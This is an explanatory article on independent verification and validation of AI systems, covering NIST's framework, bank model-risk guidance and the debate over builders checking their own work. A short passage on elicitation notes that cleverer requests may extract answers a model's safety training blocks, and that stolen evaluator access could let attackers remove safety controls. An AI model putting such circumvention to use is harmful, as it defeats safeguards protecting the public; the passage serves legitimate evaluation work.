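# Separating those who verify and validate AI systems from those who build and test them

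## What is separated from what

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), people who did not develop a system evaluate it. Engineers of military and space software have used IV&V for decades, and US agencies now recommend versions of it for artificial intelligence. In AI, the builder is the team or company that designs and trains a system or assembles it into a product. Separation is meant to address two possible problems with builders. They may be unable to see their own mistakes, because the assumptions that produced a mistake also shape the tests they write. Or they may see a mistake and play it down, because their managers want the system released. People disagree about how well separation solves either problem and how much it costs.

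### Four activities and one loan model

Test, evaluation, verification and validation are usually grouped under the abbreviation TEVV, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses for AI. An example makes them easier to distinguish. Suppose a bank wants a model to screen applications for personal loans. A team of data scientists trains the model on the bank's records of past loans. The model uses each application to estimate the chance that the applicant will default. The bank declines anyone whose estimated chance is above 8 per cent and passes the rest to a loan officer.

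To test the model, somebody runs it on 20,000 old applications that were not in its training data and finds that 3.1 per cent of the applicants it would have approved went on to default. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) defines testing as a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for determining something measurable. Its examples include scoring a system on a fixed dataset and sending a system many queries at once to see how it performs under the load.

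In NIST's scheme, evaluation is any documented determination of how far a system meets a set of criteria, and testing is one of many ways to do it. An evaluator of the loan model might also interview loan officers or compare the model with a rival product. Test and evaluation together amount to running a system and measuring its performance, which produces evidence. At a bank, the data scientists can do much of this themselves. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011, allows for testing by a model's developers together with its users.

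Verification asks whether the system meets its written specification. Suppose the bank's specification requires the model to send any form with a blank income box to a loan officer without scoring it. A verifier submits some forms with the box blank and finds that the software fills in the average income of all applicants and scores the forms anyway. The figure of 3.1 per cent did not reflect this fault, because the old applications were all complete. Anybody with the specification, access to the system and enough skill could have found the fault.

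Validation checks whether the system does what its users need in the setting where they will use it, which means questioning the specification itself. The bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent them money, so applicants whom loan officers turned down appear in neither the training data nor the test data. Once in service, the model will score everyone who applies, including many people of the kind the bank used to refuse. It could meet its specification, do well on the test, and still be badly wrong about them. To notice this, a validator has to know how lending at the bank works. NIST says that validation, unlike verification, requires insight into the user of a system, and that different people tend to hold the necessary knowledge. A model's developer knows the model but rarely knows how resellers and customers will use it, while the end user knows the need and the context but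 lacks the developer's technical insight.

Actual usage is looser than these definitions. Machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean a step in training. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to deal with this confusion in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Developers often used the word for curating data or tuning a model, whereas the FDA means confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. A builder may therefore truthfully report that a model "passed validation" without telling the buyer anything about whether it is fit for use. NIST has not settled the definitions either. In July 2026 it had only an outline of its planned standard on the subject, and in August it again invited comments on how to define the four terms,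 in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

Many engineers do not separate verification from validation. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a review of software at NASA, describes practitioners as carrying out the two "as a single concept aimed at making sure the software will function as required". This is reasonable, because a verifier who discovers the filled-in incomes will naturally go on to ask a validation question, whether an average makes sense for a student or a self-employed plumber.

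The disputed separation can be drawn in two places. The first is between those who build and those who check. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, publishes the main standard on verification and validation. In the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) treats the developer's own tests as part of development and excludes them from verification and validation, even where the techniques are identical. The Council instead counted everyone who writes a requirement, codes a module or runs a test as engaged in verification and validation, and reserved the label "independent" for people other than the developers. The second is between those who run the tests and those who judge the system. NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* describes these two groups as "ideally" distinct. The loan model illustrates why someone might want this separation. If the person who picked the 20,000 old applications also decides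 whether the model is fit for use, nobody else checks whether those were the right applications to pick.

### Three kinds of independence

A checker can be independent in one respect and wholly dependent in another. The Council and IEEE both distinguish technical, managerial and financial independence. NASA's current software assurance standard, as quoted in NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, makes the same distinction in nearly the same words.

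Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development, form their own view of the problem, and use their own methods and tools. It guards against errors that people too close to a solution overlook. NASA's explanation is partly that even a verification team inside the development organisation feels that the product is "theirs", and that people find it uncomfortable to look for ways they might have been wrong. Separate tools keep the checkers from repeating the builders' errors. Suppose the data scientists' script for cleaning the bank's records drops every loan that the borrower repaid late. A checker who uses the same script will get the same answer and confirm the mistake. Statisticians would call these errors correlated. When two checkers tend to go wrong on the same cases, the second adds less than it seems to. Separate tools for everything would cost too much, and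 both the Council and IEEE allow teams to share items such as compilers and simulators. The checkers should then test the shared tool to make sure it does not hide errors in the software. IEEE waives this test for off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use.

Managerial independence means that the checkers answer to someone other than the builders' managers. They decide which parts of the system to examine, by what techniques and on what schedule, and which problems to pursue. They also report their findings to the builders and to senior management at the same time, without first asking the builders' approval. This is meant to keep a development manager from steering the checkers toward the parts that work, or from softening a report before it reaches senior management. The freedom to choose what to examine matters because checkers can never look at everything. NASA says that development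 teams are larger than their independent checking teams by "orders of magnitude".

Financial independence places control of the checkers' budget outside the development organisation. Otherwise, the builders of a late project can spend the checking budget on finishing the product, or pressure the checkers by tying future funding to what they report. NASA adds that the checkers need not control the budget themselves, as long as they have enough money to finish the work and nobody can use funding to pressure them.

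Technical independence helps reviewers notice problems they would otherwise miss. Managerial and financial independence help ensure that they have time to look for problems and are free to report them. If a group of statisticians at the bank had never worked on the loan model, but the head of lending controlled their budget, they would have a fresh view of the model and a good reason not to report its flaws.

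The Federal Reserve's guidance says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A bank could read this as permission to keep its validators close to its modellers, provided the validators are good. Bank regulators also ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis from people with the expertise to make it, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to bring about changes. The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents, though it does cover a conventional loan-screening model.

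### Four arrangements

Any real organisation has to put its checkers somewhere. The Council described four arrangements that were in common use in 1993.

In the classical arrangement, the checkers work outside the developer's organisation and report to a part of the customer's organisation that has no direct role in the development. If our bank bought its loan model from a software vendor, it would hire a second firm to check the model, and that firm would report to the bank's risk committee rather than to the lending division that ordered the model. The US Navy did something similar for its Trident submarines, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. Engineers typically reserve this arrangement for software whose failure could kill people, ruin a mission or lose a great deal of money.

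The modified arrangement suits large programmes with a prime integrator, an organisation that manages the development of the whole system. The integrator hires one company to write the software and another to check it. The two companies are separate, but the integrator directs and pays both.

In the internal arrangement, one company does both jobs, but the checkers report to a different level of management from the developers. This is the separate internal team discussed in current AI debates. An example is a bank that builds its own loan model and has its own validation group. In the embedded arrangement, the checkers work alongside the developers, go to the same reviews, use the same checklists and report to the same boss. The Council thought this arrangement could "only barely" count as independent, since any independence comes from the checkers' diligence and integrity.

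| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Weakness the Council recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Kept | Kept | Kept | Findings take longer to reach the builders the further away the checkers are |
| Modified | Partly kept | Partly kept | Lost | One organisation directs and funds both builders and checkers |
| Internal | Partly kept | Partly kept | Lost | Shared culture leads to errors of omission; peer pressure can affect timely reporting; profit and expediency weigh on the team |
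| Embedded | Lost | Lost | Lost | Peer pressure; checkers may approve a faulty group decision without realising it |

The weakness of the classical form is that findings can arrive late. US Air Force representatives told the Council that findings became less timely as the distance between the two teams grew. A late finding can be nearly useless if the builders have already added further work that depends on the faulty part. Closer arrangements are faster because internal checkers already know the system, which saves the weeks an outsider spends learning it, and embedded checkers can raise a problem at the meeting where it arises. The Council considered the exchange between developers and checkers the most valuable part of verification and validation, which is a reason not to keep them as far apart as possible.

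IEEE's 2004 edition lists the same four forms but rates some of them differently. It rates the modified form as financially independent because the integrator sets aside a separate budget for checking, whereas the Council stressed that both budgets come from one source. The Council's reading seems safer, because an integrator that is behind schedule can still take money from a separate budget. IEEE rates the internal form lower than the Council does, regarding all three kinds of independence as compromised. It also adds a fifth form, "integrated", in which checkers with their own management and money work alongside the developers, giving up some technical independence for quicker feedback. The edition now in force, IEEE (2025), covers whole systems and hardware as well as software.

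None of these forms quite describes an auditor whom the builder selects and pays. Some NASA contracts allow a similar arrangement, in which the supplier chooses the firm that will check the supplier's software. NASA was uneasy about a checker under contract to the supplier, so it created surveillance teams to follow the checker's work and make sure the findings reach the right people.

### The final gate

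Independent checkers accomplish little if nothing depends on what they find. The final gate is the decision point before release where someone can still refuse a system or send it back. It developed from acceptance testing in ordinary software, which IEEE (1986), the first edition of the standard, defined as formal testing to determine whether a system meets its acceptance criteria and to let the customer decide whether to accept it.

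A gate needs a fixed version of the system. For the loan model, this version consists of the trained model, the code that prepares its inputs and the 8 per cent cut-off. The cut-off is included because moving it to 6 per cent would change who gets a loan without any change to the model. The builders hand over this version and stop altering it. The bank can later use a checksum, a short code computed from the files that changes if any of them changes, to confirm that it installed the version the checkers examined. If the checkers send the model back and the builders repair it, the repaired system is a new version, and the 1986 standard calls for repeating the checks that the change affects.

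The criteria have to exist before the results do. Suppose the bank decided in January that no more than 3 per cent of accepted applicants may default. If a test in May gives 3.1 per cent, the model has failed, and anyone who wants it released must argue openly for an exception. Without a written limit, 3.1 per cent would have looked acceptable. Since that first edition, IEEE has required a plan with methods and criteria for each phase of a project. It also defines a "critical anomaly" as a fault that the project must resolve before the checking can proceed to the next phase.

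Finally, a named person must have the power to refuse release. If the head of lending can quietly overrule that person, the refusal is only advice. The bank could also approve the model with restrictions, such as using it only for small loans or having a loan officer review every rejection. Bank regulators generally expect validation before a model's first use, but they accept earlier use in cases such as "an urgent business need", so long as the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers limits or closer monitoring. The breadth of that exception depends on who decides what is urgent.

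A system that must pass a gate still needs earlier checking. IEEE wants verification and validation to run in parallel with development, because a fault is easier to repair before other work depends on it. If checkers first see the loan model in the final week of development, they can still discover that the data omits everyone the bank refused, but the developers would then have to start again.

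### Where the views part

There are three views on who should judge an AI system. NIST favours separate teams, which an organisation can set up among its own staff. The second view is that the builders should do most of the checking, because they know the system best and can repair a fault as soon as they find it. The third calls for an outside auditor before any high-risk system is released. An outside auditor is a checker from another organisation who examines a system or company and reports a conclusion. A system is high-risk if its failure could seriously harm people or if a law classifies it as high-risk.

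Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether builders' tests miss the builders' own mistakes, and whether pressure to release changes what testers report. They also disagree about whether a separate team finds what the builders missed or mostly makes the same mistakes, whether an auditor can remain independent of a company that pays it, and whether a single examination before release is enough when the system and the world around it keep changing.

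## The case for separate teams inside the organisation

The best-known official recommendation for separate teams is in NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST recommends separating validators from builders and also from testers, but it gives each recommendation only one sentence and no reason. Most of the reasoning comes from works that NIST cites, above all the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued to banks in 2011. Regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026 and now put less weight on separation.

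### Two sentences in the framework

NIST's *Audience* (2023), the framework's chapter on who should use it, includes a diagram of the people involved in an AI system, from planning to operation. In a note to the diagram, NIST calls it "a best practice" to separate the people who build and use models from those who verify and validate them. If the bank in our example followed this practice, neither the data scientists who trained the loan model nor the lending division that will use it would validate it.

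The note applies only to work on the model itself, not to planning, data collection or deployment. NIST's *Appendix A* likewise lists evaluators among the people who design, deploy and operate a system, but not among those who develop the model.

The same appendix also recommends separating validators from testers, with the qualifier "ideally". An organisation that followed both recommendations would have three groups. Data scientists at the bank would train the loan model. A testing team would run it on the old applications and report the default rate. A validation team would then decide whether that figure, along with everything else the bank knew about the model, justified using it.

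The wording is mild, because an organisation can fall short of a best practice without breaking any rule, and "ideally" implies that many will. A company with four data scientists, for example, cannot staff three teams.

NIST also leaves the boundaries unclear. It lists testing among the developers' tasks, and it describes TEVV staff as people who examine a system or "detect and remediate problems". Somebody who repairs a model becomes one of its builders, so a different person should validate the repair, but the appendix has no rule about this.

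### MEASURE 1.3 and the Playbook

NIST groups its detailed recommendations under govern, map, measure and manage. Under MEASURE 1.3, the recommendation most directly relevant to separation, organisations should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors in regular assessments. Because of the "and/or", an organisation can comply without bringing in an outsider. The bank could involve one of its own statisticians who had not worked on the loan model.

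An organisation could comply with MEASURE 1.3 by involving the person who ran the tests, since a tester is not a front-line developer. The measure therefore does not require organisations to separate testers from validators. It also leaves open whether the experts decide anything, because an organisation can involve them in an assessment and then overrule them. NIST adds that organisations should consult users, outside specialists and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so each organisation judges how much consultation it needs.

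NIST asks for more in the Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions. Under MEASURE 1.3, NIST's *Measure* suggests that organisations examine whether their testing and validation processes give people an incentive to find risks, and check that the people who test, validate and oversee systems have enough independence, standing and resources to do so effectively. For the loan model, the bank might ask whether a validator who delays a launch loses part of a bonus, whether the validator can get a meeting with the chief risk officer, and whether the validation team has the staff to rerun a test it doubts. These questions concern validators' managerial and financial independence more than their technical independence.

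The Playbook also advises using "separate testing teams" that the organisation has already set up under two governance recommendations, GOVERN 2.1 on clear roles and lines of communication and GOVERN 4.1 on a culture of critical thinking and putting safety first. The bank should therefore create the team and decide whom it reports to before there are any test results to dispute. NIST gives the purpose as "independent decisions and course-correction".

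NIST also says that current AI systems are brittle, fail in ways that are poorly described, and do not transfer well outside the environment where their developers trained them. Bringing in people who did not develop a system, it says, helps give a fuller account of how the system performs. In the chapter on the framework's audience, NIST adds that diverse teams share ideas and assumptions more openly, which makes unspoken assumptions explicit. This is close to the argument that builders cannot see their own mistakes, though NIST makes the point about diversity, not separation.

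### Why the author of a test should not be its only judge

Testers produce evidence, and validators judge whether the evidence is enough. The argument for giving these jobs to different people starts with the choices testers make in any test. Suppose the bank's testers count a loan as defaulted only if the borrower stops paying within twelve months, although the loans run for five years. The figure of 3.1 per cent is then accurate and nothing in the results looks wrong, but someone still has to decide whether one year of repayments is enough to justify using the model.

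If the person who designed the test makes that decision, the bank learns very little from it. The tester chose twelve months because it seemed long enough, and will probably still think so when the results come in. An honest tester is as likely to do this as a dishonest one. Telling testers to be more careful would not help much, because they may have thought carefully about the period and still got it wrong. People who favour separation therefore treat it as a matter of how an organisation assigns work, rather than relying on good intentions.

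The tester also has a reason not to call the evidence insufficient, since that would mean admitting that the test plan was inadequate and doing more work just when everyone else expected to finish. A validator who did not write the plan can ask for five years of repayment data without embarrassment.

A handover between two people also requires the tester to explain the test. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on TEVV, advises evaluators to record what they could not measure and why they made particular choices. It also gives an example of an error that a second reader might catch. If an organisation sets out to measure the security of an AI system but examines only the model, its findings will omit the surrounding infrastructure and so will not reflect the security of the system. A tester who had defined security this way would regard the results as complete, whereas a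 validator who began from how the organisation uses the system would be more likely to ask about the surrounding infrastructure.

A test score is rarely conclusive by itself, and the more judgement a result requires, the more it matters who makes that judgement. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that statistical tests often cannot clearly reject a false hypothesis or confirm a true one from a sample, and that a single test is rarely enough. NIST expects AI evaluations to show tendencies and likelihoods more often than definite measures.

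Under MEASURE 1.3, NIST cites two works relevant to this argument, the IEEE standard's definition of independent verification and validation and the bank regulators' guidance of 2011. Engineers in the IEEE tradition point out that people overlook their own errors, and the bank regulators raise the problem of having a stake in the result. IEEE separates checkers from developers, and the regulators separated them from developers and users, but neither work separates validators from testers. The regulators told validators to review the developers' evidence and then carry out additional tests where necessary, so a validator would sometimes judge a test they had designed themselves.

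The recommendation in *Appendix A* therefore goes further than the works NIST cites. Following it strictly might do harm, because validators who never run a test depend entirely on what the testers choose to show them. It seems better to require only that someone besides the author of a test plan also judges it. Validators could then run as many tests as they liked, provided someone else reviewed the tests that decided the outcome.

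### Effective challenge

The 2011 bank guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC makes the most developed argument for separate internal teams. Its central idea is effective challenge, which means expert criticism that leads to changes. The agencies said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and explained what goes wrong when any of these is missing.

The regulators held that people have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are more separate from its development, and when pay and company culture reward challenge. Validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. A bank could also tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, so that a validator who found a serious fault would gain from reporting it.

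The guidance also explains why NIST might want to keep a model's users out of validation. Users have an interest in a model that works, and the regulators valued their questions. But users tend to examine the parts of a model that affect their results or pay, and they are less likely to object to an error that benefits them. If the loan model approved too many people, a lending division with sales targets might be the group in the bank least likely to object.

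Validators inside the organisation are more likely than outsiders to have the knowledge the job requires. The regulators wanted validators with technical skill who also knew the line of business and the model's intended use. A bank's own validators may know that loan officers routinely turn down seasonal workers, and so realise that the training data includes few of them. An outsider would have to find this out. Internal validators can also review the model again after release, which the 2011 guidance called for at least once a year.

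Validators need influence for their findings to lead to changes. The regulators wanted them to have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to take problems to more senior people. They also wanted the unit that receives those reports to have enough standing to get the problems fixed. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until someone had resolved them. If nobody could fix the faults within the model's basic design, the bank should reject it.

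The regulators told supervisors to judge independence by actions and outcomes, not by a separate reporting line alone. They called independence "not an end in itself" and suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validators had caused a bank to change a model or its use. This test is useful for any internal team. A validation group that has approved every model it has seen for five years has little effect, unless the models were all good enough to approve.

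They also allowed developers and users to do some of the validation where that was most effective, provided an independent party critically reviewed their work and did additional validation itself. The developer was an important source of information for judging the model's quality but could not be the only one. A supporter of separate teams can therefore accept that builders know their system best. The bank would use that knowledge but give the final judgement to someone else.

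This case is reasoned but not proven. The regulators cited supervisory and industry experience but did not compare banks with separate validators to banks without them.

### What changed in April 2026

Banks had relied heavily on the 2011 guidance, as the law firm Orrick noted in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the replacement to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The OCC also withdrew its own handbook on the subject. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

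Effective challenge survives in the new guidance, but several of the provisions that supported a separate team do not.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in the result | No such rule; those who challenge a model need enough independence to stay objective |
| Reporting lines | May support independence, which supervisors judge by actions and outcomes | Quality depends on rigour, not organisational structure; banks should watch for misaligned incentives between development and validation groups |
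| Validators' authority | Explicit authority to challenge developers and take findings higher | Enough standing and influence to bring about changes |
| Serious faults | Bar or tightly restrict use until resolved; reject the model if they are too severe | Adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model may be warranted |
| Repeat review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |

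The regulators had already said in 2011 that independence was a means to good incentives, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. But in 2011 a bank that wanted its developers to validate their own model had to explain how somebody independent would review the work. The Federal Reserve no longer sets that condition, so a validator who wants to resist pressure from a lending division has less official text to cite.

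The OCC said in April that the bank regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance leaves out. Later in the year, OCC (2026) gave bank examiners a framework for evaluating such uses, including credit decisions and fraud detection. Its section on internal audit and independent challenge shows that the idea is still present in AI supervision. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence" because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to adopt that term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the change.

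### Three lines of defence

Banks often place validators in a wider arrangement called the three lines of defence. Osterrieder's teaching slides on model risk list this arrangement under SR 11-7's heading of governance, alongside oversight by the board. The first line is the part of the business that builds and uses a model and carries the risk of its failure. The second line is a risk-management group, which includes the validators and can challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

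Internal auditors assess whether the bank's whole system for managing model risk is effective, rather than validating the model again. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied that year's guidance, gives them this role, and the Federal Reserve describes it in much the same way in 2026. At our bank, an internal auditor would examine the files on the last thirty validations, not the 20,000 old applications. The auditor would look for models that went into use before the validators had finished, and for faults that the validators reported and nobody repaired. This could reveal that the validators had gradually stopped objecting, which would be hard to see from any one model.

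In this arrangement, testers are usually in the first line with the builders, and validators are in the second. A bank with three lines therefore already separates validators from testers, as NIST recommends in *Appendix A*, but it may not have the separate testing teams that the Playbook recommends. All three lines ultimately answer to the same company board, so some people consider even this much separation insufficient for high-risk systems.

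### What commenters asked for in 2022

NIST circulated an initial draft of the framework in 2022. In one diagram, it placed verification and validation inside a stage called "Test & Evaluation" and did not suggest that different people should do them. Elsewhere, NIST said that an independent third party, or experts who had not been front-line developers, should ideally evaluate whether a system's benefits outweighed its risks.

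BSA, a trade group for software companies, compared this draft with its own framework. It noted that NIST mentioned independent review only under the map heading, and asked NIST to add it under govern as well because independence mattered throughout a system's development. In BSA's framework, people not involved in development review the testing and validation records, and senior executives decide whether to release or stop a high-risk system. BSA asked NIST to add the executives' decision too. Its requests for stronger internal separation deserve some weight because its own members would have to carry it out, though this would also have cost them less than compulsory outside audits.

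CalypsoAI, a company that validated other organisations' models, told NIST that independent TEVV was "missing" from the draft. It wanted NIST to rename the test stage "Independent Test & Evaluation" and place it clearly before release. It argued that organisations often buy models that a vendor has already configured, and then have only the vendor's word that they work. CalypsoAI had an obvious commercial interest in this request, but it also wanted developers to run their own separate TEVV process. It opposed requiring several people to approve each release, and believed automated testing could replace exercises that took eight to fifteen months.

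CalypsoAI also proposed that independent testers produce the findings, and that people who understood the system's use and the conditions it would face decide whether to release it. Under the bank regulators' approach, by contrast, the builders produce most of the evidence and independent people judge it. CalypsoAI's version protects the quality of the measurements, but the decision could fall to someone who badly wants the system.

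In the final framework, NIST kept the choice between outsiders and internal experts and moved it to MEASURE 1.3. It made the recommendation firmer by dropping "ideally" and asking for regular assessments. But under the draft these people would have conducted the evaluation, whereas in the final version they are only "involved" in it. NIST did not adopt CalypsoAI's name for the test stage. It came close to meeting BSA's main request in the Playbook, which puts the separate testing teams under Govern. By January 2023 NIST had also recommended that validators and testers ideally be different people. Neither comment included that request, and NIST's reason for adding it is unclear.

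### The revision and the later NIST drafts

NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the framework's website. NIST had not released a revised version by early December 2026, and it will update the Playbook only after it does. The Playbook therefore still cites the 2011 bank guidance, which no longer applies.

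Nothing in the White House's list concerns independence, so both recommendations on separation could stay unchanged. The remark that diverse teams bring out unspoken assumptions is at greater risk of being removed. If NIST deletes it, the framework will lose one of the few passages that help explain why an organisation should want a second group to look at a system.

NIST's newer work on TEVV contains little about separation. The NIST outline of 2025 has one line on it, in a section on governance, which promises guidance on "appropriate resourcing, support, and independence of the assessors" but does not say from whom the assessors should be independent. The outline's definitions are also hard to reconcile with the advice in *Appendix A*. They make verification and validation types of evaluation, so an organisation cannot strictly keep its validators distinct from its evaluators. It could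 still keep the people who run tests apart from the people who decide what the results mean.

NIST plans to submit its draft of that standard to a private-sector committee, which may propose it to the international standards bodies. NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than any other contributor.

The draft TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026 (NIST AI 200-2) sets out a four-stage method for designing an evaluation to suit a particular organisation. Its abstract does not mention independence. NIST asked for comments on six topics, including the framework's flexibility and any kinds of evaluation it had missed, but not on who should carry out an evaluation or judge the result. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), published by the national standards body ANSI, describes the method as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations.

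## The case for leaving most checking to the builders

In many software companies, the engineers who write a program also do most of the checking. People who defend this practice argue that builders know the program, can check it quickly, and test more carefully when nobody else will do it for them. In AI, they can add that outsiders often lack the access they need to check a system well.

### What the builders know

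Suppose the bank's records of past loans came from two older computer systems, one of which stored income by the month and the other by the year. The data scientist who merged the records knows that some of the conversions were guesses, and would first test the model on applicants whose incomes were converted that way. A validator who received only the finished model and its documentation could spend weeks on it without suspecting that some incomes might be wrong.

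The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It says its members' internal teams know their systems deeply, and that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it.

The builders' knowledge of a model matters more when nobody can write a full specification. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) contrasts general-purpose models with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The classifier takes one kind of input, gives a narrow range of answers and has well-understood risks, so its testing requirements are fairly easy to write. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and its developers cannot list in advance everything it might be able to do. A verifier therefore has no complete list to work through, and someone who watched the model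 develop has a better idea of where to start.

But builders bring their assumptions to the checking as well as their knowledge. Our data scientist would check the conversions that were guesses, but probably not the ones that seemed certain. Builders may also know little about the field in which a model could do harm. The Frontier Model Forum told NIST that judging biological risks requires people such as virologists with laboratory experience, who may see routes to misuse that AI researchers would miss. A bank with separate validators could still require its data scientists to give the validators a list of the model's weak points, although some of what builders know is hard to write down.

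### Distance and delay

The US Air Force told the National Research Council that findings arrive later the further the checkers are from development. IT Revolution, in a case study of testing at Google, explains why this delay is a problem. If a separate department tests only a few times a year, developers hear about a mistake months after making it. By then they have trouble connecting the failure to the change that caused it, and they learn less from it.

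Even a nearby test team causes some delay. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, an engineer recalls sending a finished feature to a tester, who found a bug the next day. The fix took a few days, and then the tester found another. If each round takes four days, four rounds take more than two weeks.

Builders can shorten this to minutes with continuous integration, which runs automated tests whenever somebody changes the code. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, asked NIST to treat testing as "a continuous process" built into development rather than as a final step. If the bank's data scientists had written an automated test that submitted loan applications with the income box blank, they would have learned on the day they introduced the fault that the software was filling in average incomes.

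An organisation with separate validators can still do all of this. Its builders can run automated tests every hour, and its validators can start work long before the final gate. The National Research Council observed that even when the checkers work for another organisation, they typically form a close working relationship with the developers so that findings reach the developers quickly. It also reported that, in the Air Force's experience, independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, though it gave no figures. The Air Force evidently thought the delay worth accepting.

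Delay also does less harm at the end of a project than at the beginning. By the final review the builders have stopped changing the loan model, so a validator who takes two weeks delays the launch but does not leave them building on an undiscovered fault.

### Access to an AI model

Outside evaluators have mostly tested advanced AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues say in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that this limits what outsiders can learn about the risks.

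One problem for outsiders is finding out what a model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. Suppose an outsider asks a model for help with growing a dangerous virus, and the model refuses. The model may be unable to help, or its safety training may be blocking an answer it could give. If the training is blocking the answer, a cleverer request might still get it, and an evaluator who gave up too soon would report that the model was safer than it is. The builders can examine a version with less safety training and may already know which prompts and settings bring out the model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum says that such versions may help outside assessors too, but that companies need assurance about the assessors' security. It also says that few people have both skill in elicitation and deep knowledge of a relevant field.

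Outsiders also learn little from an API about safeguards inside the company. AI developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, and the risk depends partly on what those models are allowed to do and who monitors them. A company could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the real systems change constantly, so the copy could soon be out of date. If outsiders had remote access to the real systems instead, an attacker who stole an evaluator's credentials might be able to copy the model or remove its safety controls.

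These are good reasons to doubt a quick outside test, but not to do without a separate internal team, because a company can give its own validators the same access as its builders. The company also decides how much outsiders may see, so if it refuses them access, it can hardly cite their ignorance as a reason to rely on its own tests. Some AI companies have begun to let independent evaluators work inside their offices.

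The Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI companies support, concedes that repeating a developer's tests "often reveals subtle but important issues". Outsiders who repeat the tests may find that the developer ran them incorrectly, or that the scoring method has an unnoticed bias.

### Responsibility for faults

Developers who know that another team will look for their mistakes may stop looking themselves. *Better Testing, Worse Quality?* (Hendrickson, 2000) tells the story of a manager who is ordered to hire more testers. He quadruples his team, trains the new staff and improves their methods. The developers say, "They'll find all the bugs," and do less testing of their own, and customers end up with a worse product. The story explains how a larger test team could lower quality, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

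Some managers believe that having separate testers often makes developers less careful. In Slashdot's *Should Developers Do All Their Own QA?*, the head of development at The Iconic, a fashion retailer, explains why the company ended quality assurance (QA) as a separate function, saying that its developers were already testing their own work and that a second layer of advice "just makes people lazy".

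The Air Force had the opposite impression, telling the National Research Council that the mere presence of a capable independent team gave developers a significant incentive to do good work. Both accounts could be true, because Chuck's developers lost nothing when a tester found a bug, whereas an Air Force contractor presumably did not want the customer to hear about its errors from someone else. If so, the effect of independent checking depends on what happens to builders when a checker finds a fault.

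The bank could refuse to start validation until the data scientists had handed over their own test results, and then tell senior management about every fault those tests should have caught. The data scientists would remain responsible for their work, and a second group would still examine it.

### Firms that dropped their test departments

Several software firms have merged their testers into development or done without them. *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net* (Perry, 2015) reports that Yahoo removed its quality assurance team as part of a programme called Warp Drive, after smaller changes in 2013 and a larger push that ended in early 2015. Engineers could no longer pass finished code to another team for checking. The code went straight into service, and any failure affected Yahoo's customers.

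Chief architect Amotz Maimon and senior vice president Jay Rossiter said that errors fell and development became much faster. In *No More QA*, they told Perry that people who check things by hand add errors of their own. *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net* also quotes Rossiter as saying that the change "caused a paradigm shift in how engineers thought about problems", which fits the argument about responsibility.

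This evidence is weak because it comes from senior managers with an interest in the decision looking good. Yahoo was also moving at the time from large batches of code to continuous delivery, in which engineers release small changes as soon as they are ready. Small changes are easier to test and undo, so errors might have fallen even if the testers had stayed.

A drop in reported errors can also mislead, because a company that stops paying people to find faults will probably find fewer of them, as firms with traditional test departments pointed out to CIOReview. Bennett, in *Developing without a Safety Net*, accepts that reported errors fell at Yahoo but questions whether removing the team was the cause. Engineers can write automated tests only for the failures they think of, so other failures may never be counted.

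Other firms changed less than Yahoo did, or have less to report. Google (2016) turned its software engineers in test into engineers who build tools and infrastructure, but it kept a separate job of test engineer. The engineer at Microsoft describes testers who had worked for months on a system for checking that different parts of a product worked together. Developers joined them, and the system was running two weeks later. The Pragmatic Engineer took this as a sign that the team would work better without a division between developers and testers. The episode suggests that developers are good at building test tools, but it gives little evidence of how well they judge their own products.

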